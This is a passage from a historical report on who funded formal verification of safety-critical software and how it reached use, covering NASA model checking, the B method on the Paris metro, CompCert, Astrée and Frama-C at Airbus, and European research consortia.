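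The Ames group then tried to find the bug without being told where it was. Over a weekend, some of the group picked out 700 suspicious lines and others modelled them in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool the group had built after the 1997 study to translate Java programs into SPIN's language, found the deadlock. This was not quite a blind test, since the group knew roughly what kind of failure had occurred and recognised the pattern from 1997.

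The 1997 study could not have prevented the failure, because the developers wrote the faulty code after it ended. NASA had paid for a demonstration to evaluate model checking, and the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole program. The rest of the software went into space with conventional testing. The stakes were modest, since the Remote Agent was an experiment that a single command could switch off.

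### JPL and SPIN

Gerard Holzmann developed SPIN at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and later led a group at JPL that used it on mission software. NASA's results with SPIN therefore depended partly on corporate research spending. Holzmann's group also wrote coding rules that make programs easier for tools to analyse. One rule requires a fixed upper limit on every loop, so that a tool can prove the loop ends.

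From 1992 to 1996, JPL also worked with Langley and the Johnson Space Center to apply formal methods to the Space Shuttle's software requirements. Writing a formal specification of the rules for choosing which jets to fire raised 46 issues, including several minor errors, in requirements that were already very mature. A shorter, more abstract version with 24 proofs took under two person-months and raised six more issues, some of them significant. The University of Oregon's *UO Research Protects Space Vessel* (2005) describes how a JPL researcher later worked with the university to check the fault protection on Deep Impact, a $330 million mission that struck a comet in July 2005.

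### How proof can replace some tests

Makers of civil aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA that the FAA accepts as a basis for certification. Its objectives get stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. Developers meet many of them by testing each requirement and measuring how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For the most critical software, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A decision that depends on "A and B" needs at least three tests: one with both true, one with only A true and one with only B true.

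RTCA's DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), lets developers use proof for some of these objectives. They can prove that the code meets a requirement instead of running a set of test cases. They must show that the method is sound and the tool is trustworthy, and they still have to test the finished software on its real hardware. Under the previous standard, DO-178B, applicants had to justify formal methods as an "alternative method". The supplement removes this burden, according to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*.

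According to Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, the supplement's drafters wanted proof to be "at least as good as" the conventional approach. Whether it is can be hard to judge, because DO-178C leaves much of its reasoning unstated. The FAA later paid Langley to write out the arguments that the standard contains or implies.

Langley's influence on the rules started earlier. Butler and colleagues say two of its staff were instrumental in getting formal methods into DO-178B, and another did the same for DO-254, the standard for electronic hardware. This is the group's own account. Dutle claims only that the branch was involved in DO-333. Airbus also had relevant experience, since it had already used a proof tool on flight control software for the A380.

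NASA's part is clearer after 2011, when it paid for worked examples. In 2012 Langley commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show how a company might use the supplement, and Cofer and Miller (2014) applied three kinds of formal method to a realistic flight guidance system. Langley then paid for trial runs of the process by which a company shows that a tool is trustworthy. According to NASA, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa ran one between 2014 and 2016 for a model checker called Kind 2. Another team ran one for Java PathFinder. Both trials were simulations and did not approve a tool for use on a real aircraft.

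### What reached aircraft

Rockwell Collins took up formal methods, as Langley had hoped. By 1996 four of its engineers had the necessary skills, and it was hiring a full-time specialist to bring the methods into its products. With money from NASA's aviation safety programme, the company and the University of Minnesota built software that translated engineers' existing design diagrams into a form a model checker could read. This avoided writing specifications by hand, which had taken most of the hours on the AAMP5.

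The company used the translator on the FCS 5000, a flight control system for business and regional jets. Formal verification of an early version of the logic that selects flight modes found 26 errors, 17 of them with the model checker. The company's engineers thought ordinary tests and reviews could have missed 13 of those 17. On the ADGS-2100, a cockpit display system for airliners, engineers checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions. By the end of that project, the product's developers were running the checks themselves after every design change. These are the strongest cases of NASA-supported methods improving aircraft products, though they relied on cheaper and more automatic methods than the AAMP5 proofs.

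The US Air Force paid for a comparison of model checking and testing, in which two teams worked independently on part of the flight software for a Lockheed Martin drone. The model-checking team reported 12 errors, while the testing team spent nearly 50% more time and found none. But Miller notes that the testing was not comprehensive, and none of the 12 errors was serious enough to affect flight safety.

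Honeywell's experience was less encouraging. NASA supported the verification of DEOS, an operating system that Honeywell was developing for its Primus Epic cockpit. Model checking worked on an early version, but Honeywell then added a feature that let programs use each other's spare processor time, which made the number of states too large for the method. In 2002 Honeywell and SRI were still looking for a replacement that combined model checking with proof.

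It is harder to say what the companies would have done without public money. Rockwell Collins was interested in formal methods before the AAMP5 project, having joined an industry study of them in 1991, and it contributed 41 percent of the project's hours. Yet its *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) lists NASA, the NSA, DARPA and two Air Force bodies as sponsors of its projects. The company was willing to use formal verification in its products, but after two decades it still shared the cost of developing the methods with public agencies.

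## Paris rail operators and the B method

NASA mostly paid companies to try formal verification on their existing designs. In Paris, the money came from a customer, the public corporation RATP, which runs the city's metro. RATP needed software to keep trains from colliding, and it came to require proof as a condition of purchase.

### SACEM on RER line A

Line A of the RER, the regional rail network, crosses Paris from east to west and was the most crowded line in the city by the early 1980s. RATP and the national railway SNCF wanted to cut the interval between its trains from 2 minutes 30 seconds to 2 minutes, which would raise capacity by 25%. They ordered SACEM, a computer system that compares each train's speed and position with a safe limit and brakes if the train exceeds it. Three companies built it, led by GEC Alsthom.

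SACEM was the first French signalling system in which software played a major part in safety. Dehbonei and Mejia, who both worked for GEC Alsthom, point out in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* that engineers had well-established safety procedures for electronic and electromechanical equipment but none for software.

The supplier, GEC Alsthom, was the first to suggest proof. Pierre Chapront, a technical director there, thought it would be impossible to test the new system exhaustively, and in about 1980 he came across Tony Hoare's method of proving programs. An engineer using the method writes down what must be true before and after each procedure runs, then proves that the code leads from one to the other. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed both the supplier and RATP for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*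 and found that RATP had been sceptical at first.

RATP soon had reason to doubt its tests too. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), the operator's own account, reports that trials on the track showed unsafe behaviour after the validation stage had ended. The proofs did not resolve the doubt, because they covered procedures one at a time and nobody knew whether the results were consistent with each other.

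RATP therefore asked Jean-Raymond Abrial, the independent consultant who had originated the Z notation, for a technical audit. *A note on Jean-Raymond Abrial (1938–2025)* (Bowen and Habrias, 2025) quotes his recollection of it. The audit lasted three weeks and was meant to establish whether the methods in use guaranteed that the final product matched its original specification. Abrial could not answer because he had never seen a specification. RATP replied that there wasn't one and asked for a course on how to write it.

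A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, then wrote the missing specification. Craigen and colleagues say the team used B, Abrial's new method, but according to Bonvoisin's slides for the same talk, it used Z. The team worked down from the overall requirements and up from the existing proofs of the code, and found 15 to 20 differences where the two met. RATP's head of safety software, Pelhate (2001), in *B*, counts about 20 errors in design and coding and says that SACEM entered service a year late. The reliability manager at GEC Alsthom, the supplier, told the survey only that B had "confirmed the validity" of the earlier proofs.

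The work was expensive. Craigen and colleagues put the formal methods effort at 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of verified code, or about 13 hours a line. At 1,600 hours a year, that is 75 person-years, three times the effort for the similarly sized seL4 kernel. The SACEM team had to do its early proofs by hand. The formal methods work saved nothing on testing, but RATP reports that nobody has detected any unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation.

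The survey's claim that SACEM also removed the need for another railway line was too optimistic. In February 1989, three months before SACEM reached its full capacity, the French prime minister approved two new lines to relieve line A. One of them became line 14 of the metro.

### How the B method works

The engineers on SACEM proved an existing program correct, whereas engineers using the B method write the program and its proof together, starting from a specification and adding detail in steps.

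Take a line divided into numbered sections, with two trains on it. A computer reserves sections for each train, and no section may belong to both. The developer first writes an abstract machine, which describes the data and the operations on it in the language of sets and ignores how a computer would store them. Let X be the set of sections reserved for train 1 and Y the set reserved for train 2. The machine has an invariant, a condition that must hold at all times:

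X ∩ Y = ∅

This means X and Y share no sections. Bowen and Habrias give a similar invariant for real metros, namely that the safety zones around the trains never overlap.

Now suppose the developer writes an operation that reserves section s for train 1 by adding s to X. The tool responds with a proof obligation, a statement that the developer must prove before going on:

if X ∩ Y = ∅, then (X ∪ {s}) ∩ Y = ∅

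The statement is false if s is already in Y, so the proof fails, which shows that a check is missing. The developer changes the operation so that it adds s to X only if s is not in Y, and otherwise does nothing. The new obligation is easy to prove.

The next step is refinement, which replaces the abstract description with something closer to code. A computer could store the reservations in a table called Owner, with one entry for each section: 0 if it is free, 1 if train 1 has it and 2 if train 2 has it. The developer states how the table relates to the sets:

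X = {s : Owner(s) = 1} and Y = {s : Owner(s) = 2}

The refined operation sets Owner(s) to 1 if it is currently 0, and otherwise does nothing. A second proof obligation requires it to have the same effect as the abstract operation, which gives three cases:

- If Owner(s) is 0, the abstract operation adds s to X. The refined one changes the entry to 1, which means the same thing.
- If Owner(s) is 1, then s is already in X, so adding it again changes nothing. The refined operation also changes nothing.
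- If Owner(s) is 2, then s is in Y, and both operations do nothing.

A real development may go through several refinements. The last version uses only constructions simple enough for a tool to translate into a programming language such as Ada:

`if Owner(S) = 0 then Owner(S) := 1; end if;`

The developer must also prove that every number fits within the computer's integer range, a check missing from the proof of binary search. To change the program, engineers change the B model and prove it again rather than editing the generated code by hand.

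These proofs do not show that the table matches the trains' real positions, because that depends on sensors outside the model. Pelhate adds that B suits sequential code that runs without interruption, and that it does not cover real-time behaviour or the underlying system software.

### Météor, the driverless line 14

Line 14, known as Météor while RATP was planning it, opened on 15 October 1998 with seven stations. Its trains could run 85 seconds apart with no staff on board, so no driver could step in if the software went wrong. RATP had required its supplier, Matra Transport, to use B for the part of the software that protects trains. This part calculates where each train is and how far it may go, monitors its speed and applies the brakes.

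The proved software had 1,150 B components, from which tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) compares line 14 with a later B project, the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport. The last row of the table below is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the B model, in lines | 115,000 | 183,000 |
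| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that people had to prove | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Approximate number that people had to prove | 2,250 | 1,440 |

The shuttle's model was more than 50% larger but needed about a third fewer manual proofs. This is a far better trend than one would expect from the seL4 rule of thumb for effort, though the two projects proved different kinds of property.

*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented the project to other researchers as a successful large-scale use of B. Its references include two internal handbooks, one on using B and one on validating the results, so the method needed in-house rules as well as tools. The developers ran no unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, on the proved parts, but they still tested the assembled system. RATP also drew up its own tests for the finished software, which are described in Boulanger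 and Gallardo's *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*.

According to Bonvoisin, the software never needed modification in 18 years of daily use. This claim is specific, but it comes from the customer, which had chosen the method, and it covers the whole process, including RATP's separate tests. RATP replaced the line's automatic driving system in 2024 as part of an extension, according to RATP Group's *Automated metros* (2026).

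### Who paid for B, the software and the line

Private companies paid for much of the early work on B. The oil company BP developed a set of tools called the B-Toolkit, and GEC Alsthom built its own with Abrial's support. Neither set was a product that RATP could simply tell another supplier to use.

In 1993 RATP began paying to develop the method for industrial use. On Abrial's suggestion, a company called Digilog developed the tools into Atelier B, which checks B models, generates the proof obligations, proves most of them automatically and translates the result into code. *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) credits "major investments" by RATP, SNCF and INRETS, a public institute for transport research, but gives no amounts. The first version came out in 1994 and the industrial version in 1998, the year Paris Metro Line 14 opened, according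 to *Atelier B, from Steria to Clearsy* (2025). ClearSy, a company founded in 2001 to develop the method, now maintains Atelier B and has offered a free version since 2008.

Matra wrote the line's software under contract to RATP, so the price of the line included the software. Zembri-Mary (2010), in *Mega Urban Transport Projects and Risks*, puts the line's total cost at €1.35 billion for all nine stations. The state, the region and the city provided 80%, and RATP borrowed the rest. The Transit Costs Project's *Line 14* gives a total of €1.21 billion.

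None of these accounts gives a price for the software. Pelhate says only that software developed in B cost about as much as software developed and validated by conventional methods. For a rough estimate, SACEM's prototype and commercial versions together took 315,000 hours, including hardware. At an assumed €100 an hour, the same effort on line 14 would have cost about €32 million, or a little over 2% of the larger total, and the proofs would have been only part of that effort.

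### Why RATP wanted proof

RATP bought and operated its trains and was also responsible for certifying their safety. A supplier could move on after finishing a contract, but RATP would run the system for decades and answer for any accident. It had also seen the consequences of finding errors late. SACEM had started a year late, and Atelier B's *The Big Picture* (2021) traces the choice of B for line 14 partly to budget and schedule problems with an automatic pilot for line D of the Lyon metro.

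RATP could also judge what it was buying. It trained ten people to monitor projects that used formal methods, and its staff read the specifications to check whether they were complete. Few customers have that expertise. Developing it would have been hard to justify for a single purchase, but RATP had a whole network to renew.

RATP put the requirement into the contract for a line that already had funding, so Matra knew it would be paid for the work. Companies that built systems to meet the Orange Book criteria had no such guarantee, and that difference probably mattered more than any difference in technology.

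### How companies took B to other cities

By the end of 1991, before Atelier B was available, GEC Alsthom had specified, refined and proved the software for a speed control system on the Calcutta metro entirely in B, using its own and BP's tools. The company wanted an up-to-date replacement for obsolete hardware, and it saw formal methods as a selling point in export markets. On a similar system for SNCF, however, it left out part of the proof to meet its deadlines.

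Matra also kept using B, and by 2001 was applying it to all its projects, even to parts unrelated to safety. Siemens later took over the business and adapted the approach from line 14 for the Canarsie line of the New York subway, where trains with the new control system had to share tracks with trains without it. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the Siemens team first saw B as an extra burden but concluded that the total cost, including certification, was lower than with conventional development. Alstom used B in Urbalis 400, a train control product now running on more than 100 lines worldwide.

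This is substantial evidence that proof does not always need a subsidy. Two large companies kept paying for it for decades because they could reuse the same models from one line to the next. They still depended on public transport authorities to buy the finished systems, and those authorities usually had to satisfy a safety regulator. Public money had first funded the method's development and now funded purchases of the systems built with it.

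### EN 50128 and proof by the buyer

When RATP began renewing its older metro lines in the early 2000s, it could no longer require B by name, because only Alstom and Siemens used the method and European procurement rules required fair competition. Its tenders therefore asked for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate.

The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, was of limited help to RATP. The first edition, published in 2001, highly recommended formal methods for software at the two highest safety levels. Ter Beek and colleagues at one point describe them as mandatory at the top level, but Bonvoisin explains that the standard also accepted processes based entirely on tests. Some suppliers used such processes, or used modelling tools without proof. The standard's successor, EN 50716, keeps the recommendation and puts more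 weight on modelling in general.

RATP responded by paying for proof separately from the supplier's development. It commissioned a tool, Prover Certifier, from Prover Technology and gave it to two suppliers, Ansaldo and Thales, who could then prove properties of their software without changing how they wrote it. Thales used the tool on interlocking systems, which stop a signal from letting a train onto a route until the route is safe.

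From 2010, RATP's own engineers also did this. Their method, PERF, translates a supplier's finished code into a formal model and searches for a way to violate each safety requirement. Each time RATP used it, PERF revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed, and the suppliers could fix them before the line opened. This is a stronger argument for proof than line 14's clean record, because the software had already been through the usual checks. The first use on a system costs about as much as conventional validation, but later changes are much cheaper to check. RATP estimates that replacing validation tests with proof cuts total validation work by roughly 25%.

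RATP paid for an independent check of the line 1 software, which Siemens had developed in B. In 2009, ClearSy reviewed the models and the Ada code, examined the rules that engineers had added to help the prover, and ran the proofs again. RATP also commissioned OVADO, a tool that checks the data describing each line, such as track layouts and speed limits, because correct software can still cause an accident if that data is wrong. Siemens built a similar tool, which in its first trial found the three errors deliberately placed in the data and one that was already there.

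Other French buyers have adopted the same approach. Prover (2022), whose own tools support the modelling language HLL, describes it as the standard language that tenders now require and gives SNCF's new ARGOS signalling programme as an example.

### Did B stay in a niche?

B has stayed mostly in the railways. Elsewhere, the French statistics institute INSEE used it for the 1990 census, the smart card company Gemplus used it in research, and ClearSy's timeline lists work on how Peugeot cars function. But ter Beek and colleagues, one of whom works for ClearSy, report that industrial use of B for software has declined outside the railways. They attribute the decline to the expertise B requires and the cost of proving every obligation.

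Abrial offered similar reasons in 2007. *Formal Methods* lists programmers who are not used to constructing proofs, tools that work poorly on a large scale, and requirements documents that are almost non-existent or far too long. The railways had all these problems too. SACEM had no specification at all, its engineers began without tools, and Bonvoisin says that skilled people were hard to find until the mid-2000s. But the railways also had a few large customers who would pay to solve these problems and then buy the result repeatedly.

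The customers were only partly responsible for B's success, because train protection is also unusually well suited to the method. The most important requirement, that trains must not collide, is easy to state and seldom changes. Much of the software is sequential, and a stopped train is usually safe, so a program that detects a fault can apply the brakes. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, and the requirements for most commercial software change far more often.

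## French public institutes and the tools CompCert, Frama-C and Astrée

Airbus wanted proof that its flight control programs would not fail, because an aircraft in flight has no safe state to fall back on. It got most of the tools for this from French public research.

Four public institutions did most of the work on these tools: Inria, the national institute for computer science; CNRS, the national research centre for all the sciences; the École normale supérieure (ENS), a selective university in Paris; and the atomic energy commission (CEA), which has a software laboratory called CEA-List. All four employ researchers in permanent posts, so a small team can work on one program for a decade without its members needing a new grant to keep their jobs. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory behind the analyser Astrée in 1976 and 1977, about 25 years before work on the tool began. Xavier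 Leroy of Inria won the first grant for the CompCert compiler in 2005 and still leads its development.

Grants came on top of these salaries. The national research agency, ANR, typically funded a project for three or four years. Its grants to public institutes normally pay for extra costs, such as temporary staff, but not for permanent researchers. The *Partners* page for VERASCO, one such project, lists three permanent Inria scientists working with a doctoral student and a programmer.

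### What CompCert proves

A compiler translates the code a programmer writes into instructions for a processor. If the compiler makes a mistake, a proof about the original code may not hold for the program that runs. Makers of critical software used to guard against this by reviewing the instructions by hand and turning off the compiler's optimisations, which speed up programs by rearranging them.

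CompCert compiles most of the C language, and its developers have proved that it preserves the meaning of programs. They wrote the compiler and its proof in the proof assistant Rocq, which Inria researchers began developing in the 1980s under the name Coq. Rocq is free, so its development depended mainly on salaries at Inria, CNRS and French universities. Some project money also helped, and Inria's *Grants and contracts* lists an ANR project from 2011 to 2014 on running proof assistants on several processors at once, along with work on proof tools at a joint centre with Microsoft. CompCert also relies on OCaml, an Inria programming language in which Astrée and Frama-C are written.

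Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), states the main theorem in roughly this form:

if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

Here S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and S ⇓ B means that S runs with behaviour B. A behaviour records whether the program ends and what its inputs and outputs are. The theorem covers only source programs that never do anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. It also allows the compiler to refuse a program, so even a compiler that refused every program would satisfy it. Users therefore still need tests to find out whether CompCert accepts their code.

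One step of compilation shows how the proof works. A program can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the places where it holds the numbers it is working on. The compiler must decide which variables can share a register. Suppose a is in register R1, and x and y share R2:

| Source program | Compiled program | Source value if a = 5 | Register value |
|---|---|---|---|
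| x = a + 1 | R2 = R1 + 1 | x = 6 | R2 = 6 |
| y = x × 2 | R2 = R2 × 2 | y = 12 | R2 = 12 |
| return y + a | return R2 + R1 | 17 | 17 |

After the second line, x is still 6 in the source program, but its register contains 12. This is harmless because the program never reads x again. The proof therefore requires a register to match its variable only while the program still needs that variable. It then shows that every kind of instruction preserves this condition. By induction, the two programs produce the same outputs. If the compiler had put a and x in the same register, the first line would have overwritten a and the answer would have been 18.

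Good methods for choosing registers are hard to prove correct, so Leroy's team left the choice to unproved code and proved a small checker instead. The checker stops compilation if two variables needed at the same time share a register.

The CompCert proof had taken about 3 person-years by 2009. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives a later total of 4 person-years and 50,000 lines of Rocq. That is about a sixth of the 25 person-years spent on seL4. At an assumed full cost of €100,000 per person-year, the proof cost only €400,000. This estimate leaves out the decades of work on Rocq, without which the team would have had to build a proof assistant first.

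### Testing the compiler, and using it

Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. If the same program gives different answers when built with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found in three years. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code without warning, but CompCert's errors were in parts that its proof did not cover.

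By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no such errors, after about six years of processor time. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes this result on the blog of Richard Lipton, one of the 1979 critics of program verification.

Ordinary compilers later did almost as well on this test. Regehr, a member of the Utah team, ran a million random programs through each of two later versions of CompCert and found no errors. GCC, a widely used free compiler, made one mistake in the first million and none in the second. Random testing therefore no longer gave much reason to prefer CompCert. But CompCert's proof still covered programs that Csmith would never generate, and it could serve as evidence for certification.

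That use took a long time to arrive. In 2014 Inria licensed CompCert to AbsInt, a German company that sells verification tools. In 2025 Blazy, one of CompCert's developers, listed emergency power generators and flight navigation among its commercial uses. AbsInt completed the compiler's qualification for an aircraft computer early in 2026, 21 years after the first grant, which lasted three years. The computer is used on the ATR 42 and ATR 72, regional aircraft from a company that Airbus half owns. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this was the first time that using a compiler had earned certification credit for critical aircraft software. A developer can now prove something about the source code and use that proof to replace some tests of the compiled program.

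CompCert's guarantee still depends on some unproved parts. Users have to trust the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, as well as the software that turns the Rocq version into a working compiler. The team has reduced the number of unproved parts by adding a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015.

### Astrée and intervals

Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or computing a number too large to store. It uses abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact values of a variable with a simpler description that includes all of them, the simplest being an interval.

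One of the examples in École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* contains a variable that starts at 5 and then repeatedly changes as follows:

X = 0.9 × X + 35

Ignoring rounding, an interval analysis would go like this:

1. At the start, X is in [5, 5].
2. After one round X may be 39.5, so the interval becomes [5, 39.5]. After another it becomes [5, 70.55].
3. The upper end would keep creeping towards 350 without reaching it. To finish, the analyser tries a much wider interval, such as [5, 1000]. This jump is called widening.
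4. It checks whether another round could take X outside the interval. The ends become 39.5 and 935, which are both inside, so X can never leave [5, 1000].

Suppose the program also computes 1 / (500 − X). This is safe because X never exceeds 350, but the analyser's interval for X includes 500, so it must warn of a possible division by zero. The interval [5, 400] would also have passed the check and would have avoided this false alarm.

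False alarms are the main practical problem. If an analyser raises one for just 1% of operations, a program with 100,000 operations will produce 1,000 of them. Mauborgne recalls in his slides, *ASTRÉE*, that Airbus evaluated the existing tools and wanted one that handled decimal arithmetic correctly. It could not hire highly trained specialists or investigate many false alarms. Airbus and the ENS researchers both took part in Daedalus, a European Union project that ran from 2000 to 2002. During the project, Patrick Cousot argued that an analyser could be much more precise if its designers specialised it for one family of programs.

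The team started Astrée from scratch in late 2001 and specialised it for programs that repeatedly read sensors and calculate commands. In November 2003 it analysed the Airbus A340's main flight control software, which had 132,000 lines of C. The run took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no alarms, which proved that the program had no run-time errors.

In January 2004 the team began extending Astrée to the A380's flight control code, which Cousot (2007) puts at a million lines. Airbus was using the tool on this code by the end of 2004, before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. The A340 is the better-documented success because École Normale Supérieure gives the running time and alarm count for it but not for the A380.

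A later analysis shows how much work a user may have to do. Delmas and Souyris describe in *Astrée* (2007) how Airbus engineers ran the tool on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. The engineers traced some of these to a routine that the program used in many places. Astrée was widening too soon, so its estimate of the possible values grew at least 200-fold each time the program used the routine. No user setting could fix this, so Airbus sent ENS a small example, and the researchers added an option to widen less often. That cut the alarms to 327, and the engineers moved on to the next cause.

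ENS and Airbus then tried to extend the method to software in which several tasks run at once. Airbus provided a program of 1.6 million lines. After four years the new version, AstréeA, could analyse all of it but still raised many alarms, according to ANR's *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*. ANR then paid for another four years.

### How Airbus replaced unit tests with proof

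Astrée can show that a program will not fail with a run-time error, but not that it calculates the right answer. For that, Airbus used Caveat, which CEA developed. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus had used Caveat in development since 2002.

A unit test for a function that limits a command to between −30 and 30 might try −31, 0 and 31. With Caveat, an engineer instead writes the requirement in logic: the result must be −30 for any input below −30, 30 for any input above 30, and otherwise equal to the input. Another engineer can write the code in the usual way. The tool then works backwards through the code to find what must be true at the start for the requirement to hold at the end, and tries to prove that this is always true. Airbus called this "unit proof".

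*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy et al., 2013) reports that unit proof replaced some testing of critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Under DO-178B, Airbus had to negotiate this with the certification authorities. Engineers checked by hand that the requirements specified every output in every situation, and they examined the compiled code to make sure the proofs still applied to it. Even so, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. An Airbus engineer and a Dassault engineer were among the article's five authors, so the comparison is the users' own assessment.

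Unit proof checks functions one at a time, so it can miss a case where one function relies on a wrong assumption about what another does. Airbus still tested the assembled software on real hardware, which also exposed hardware faults. Around 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable way to prove that a whole aircraft program met its requirements.

Frama-C, the successor to Caveat, is an open-source set of tools that can share their results. It came out of an ANR project, led by CEA-List, that began in 2005. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes how CEA and Airbus worked to increase the share of proofs that Frama-C's proof tool completes automatically. Going from 80% to 99% would leave engineers with 1 proof in 100 to finish instead of 20.

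Dassault Aviation used Frama-C experimentally on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the conditions it wanted to check, and other Frama-C tools proved the rest. Dassault could not calculate any saving on testing, because its engineers had previously checked these conditions by reasoning alone.

### Was Airbus or the state the decisive sponsor?

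| | CompCert | Astrée and AstréeA | Caveat and Frama-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Inria and university partners | CNRS, ENS and, from 2007, Inria | CEA, with Inria on Frama-C |
| National grants | CompCert, 2005–2008; Verasco, €912,851 | ASTRÉE, 2002–2006; AstréeA, €517,939 | CAT, €1,012,938; U3CAT, €1.8 million |
| European projects | ASSUME, 2015–2018 | Daedalus, 2000–2002 | ES_PASS, shared with other tools |
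| Airbus's part | Partner in Verasco; advice on the 2026 qualification | Flight software; engineers to investigate alarms | Trials, certification and work on automatic proof |

Of the European projects in the table, only Daedalus had money from the European Union itself. ASSUME and ES_PASS belonged to ITEA, an industrial research programme subsidised by national governments. The Verasco grant, described in ANR's *Formally-verified static analyzers and compilers*, also covered an analyser similar to Astrée, and the team set out to prove that this new analyser was itself correct.

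The four national grants with known amounts add up to about €4.2 million, but they paid for only part of the work. Frama-C's *Unification of Critical C Code Analysis Techniques* (2010) lists a total budget of €4.4 million for U3CAT, of which public funding covered €1.8 million, or 41%. The partners, including CEA, Inria, Airbus and Dassault, had to provide the rest. If the same proportion held for the other three projects, the four together would have cost about €10 million. Some of the partners' share was also public money, because CEA and Inria pay their staff mostly from state budgets.

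Airbus's own spending is the largest gap in these figures. The company provided programs, engineers and years of negotiation with regulators, but their cost does not appear in any of the project accounts. Airbus was also an official partner in several of the subsidised projects and coordinated AstréeA. The French state owns about a tenth of the company, so it was not a purely private sponsor.

The case for crediting the state is strongest for CompCert. Its list of grants includes only public research institutions as participants in the first project, and Airbus joined later. Astrée depended much more on Airbus, because the researchers specialised it for Airbus programs and needed real code to work on. But the theory behind it already existed, and public institutions employed the people who built it. Caveat is harder to judge, since Airbus and CEA were already publishing joint results in 1999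 and Airbus arranged the tool's acceptance for certification.

The state was probably decisive in creating the tools, and Airbus in getting them used in aircraft development. Moy and Ledinot report that aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, so Airbus had a strong financial reason to want the tools. Yet it joined publicly funded projects instead of building an analyser or a verified compiler alone. Neither sponsor withdrew during the main development, so there is no direct evidence of what either would have done without the other.

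### Who maintains the tools now

CompCert's list of grants ends in 2018, but the compiler has continued to improve. Its news page lists new versions in September 2025 and February 2026, each updated to work with a new version of Rocq. AbsInt contributes to development and sells a commercial version with technical support, while Inria's researchers remain involved. AbsInt has also sold Astrée since 2009. In its *Release notes*, AbsInt promises two major releases of its tools a year and lists 25.04, from April 2025, as the current version of several of them.

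Frama-C still depends more directly on the state. CEA-List maintains it, although TrustInSoft, a company that grew out of the lab, sells analysis based on it. Much of the newer public money is for security rather than aircraft. Prevosto's *Le projet LEIA* describes a one-year project to make Frama-C easier to use on software that changes often, which began in June 2021 under a national cybersecurity programme. In 2022 the defence procurement agency, DGA, started a partnership to adapt Frama-C and another CEA tool to the security products it buys. CEA-List reports that the results led to two more projects, one to build the new methods into Frama-C.

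## University consortia paid by European programmes and the US National Science Foundation

French public institutes could keep a few permanent researchers on one tool for decades. The European Commission and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) more often paid for consortia of several universities, sometimes with companies, that worked on one problem for three to five years. The best-documented example is DEPLOY, a European project in which companies tried formal methods on their own products and reported what went wrong.

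### ESPRIT

The European Community's research programme ESPRIT paid for two related projects, RAISE and LaCoS, between 1985 and 1995. RAISE produced a specification language, a method for refining specifications into programs, and a set of tools. Users could prove each refinement step, but the method did not require any proofs. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists two industrial users of the tools, the computer maker ICL and the engineering group Asea Brown Boveri.

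ESPRIT then funded LaCoS because, according to the project's CORDIS entry, industry still needed evidence that formal methods could work in large applications. Companies applied RAISE to real projects, and the developers improved it in response. The language and tools are still available from the RAISE website.

ProCoS, a third ESPRIT project, was basic research. UFPE's *Provably Correct Systems* describes how the project aimed to connect requirements, programs, compilers and hardware by proved transformations, so that no step from requirement to chip would go unproved. A working group of 24 academic and industrial partners formed around it and held its last major meeting in April 1997, according to Formal Methods Wiki's *ProCoS WG*. ProCoS produced mathematical theories rather than a product, but American universities took up a very similar plan in 2016.

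### RODIN, DEPLOY and Event-B

In the early 2000s Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had invented the B method, was developing a successor called Event-B. He and researchers at Newcastle, Southampton and Åbo Akademi in Finland put together a proposal for European money, as one of them recalls on the website of HHU, the university in Düsseldorf. It led to two grants, both coordinated by Newcastle. Newcastle University's *Improved Processes for the Development of Dependable Systems* gives the amounts:

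| Project | Dates | EU grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RODIN | September 2004 to August 2007 | €3,171,000 | Build open-source tools for Event-B |
| DEPLOY | February 2008 to April 2012 | €12,403,399 | Get companies to use them |

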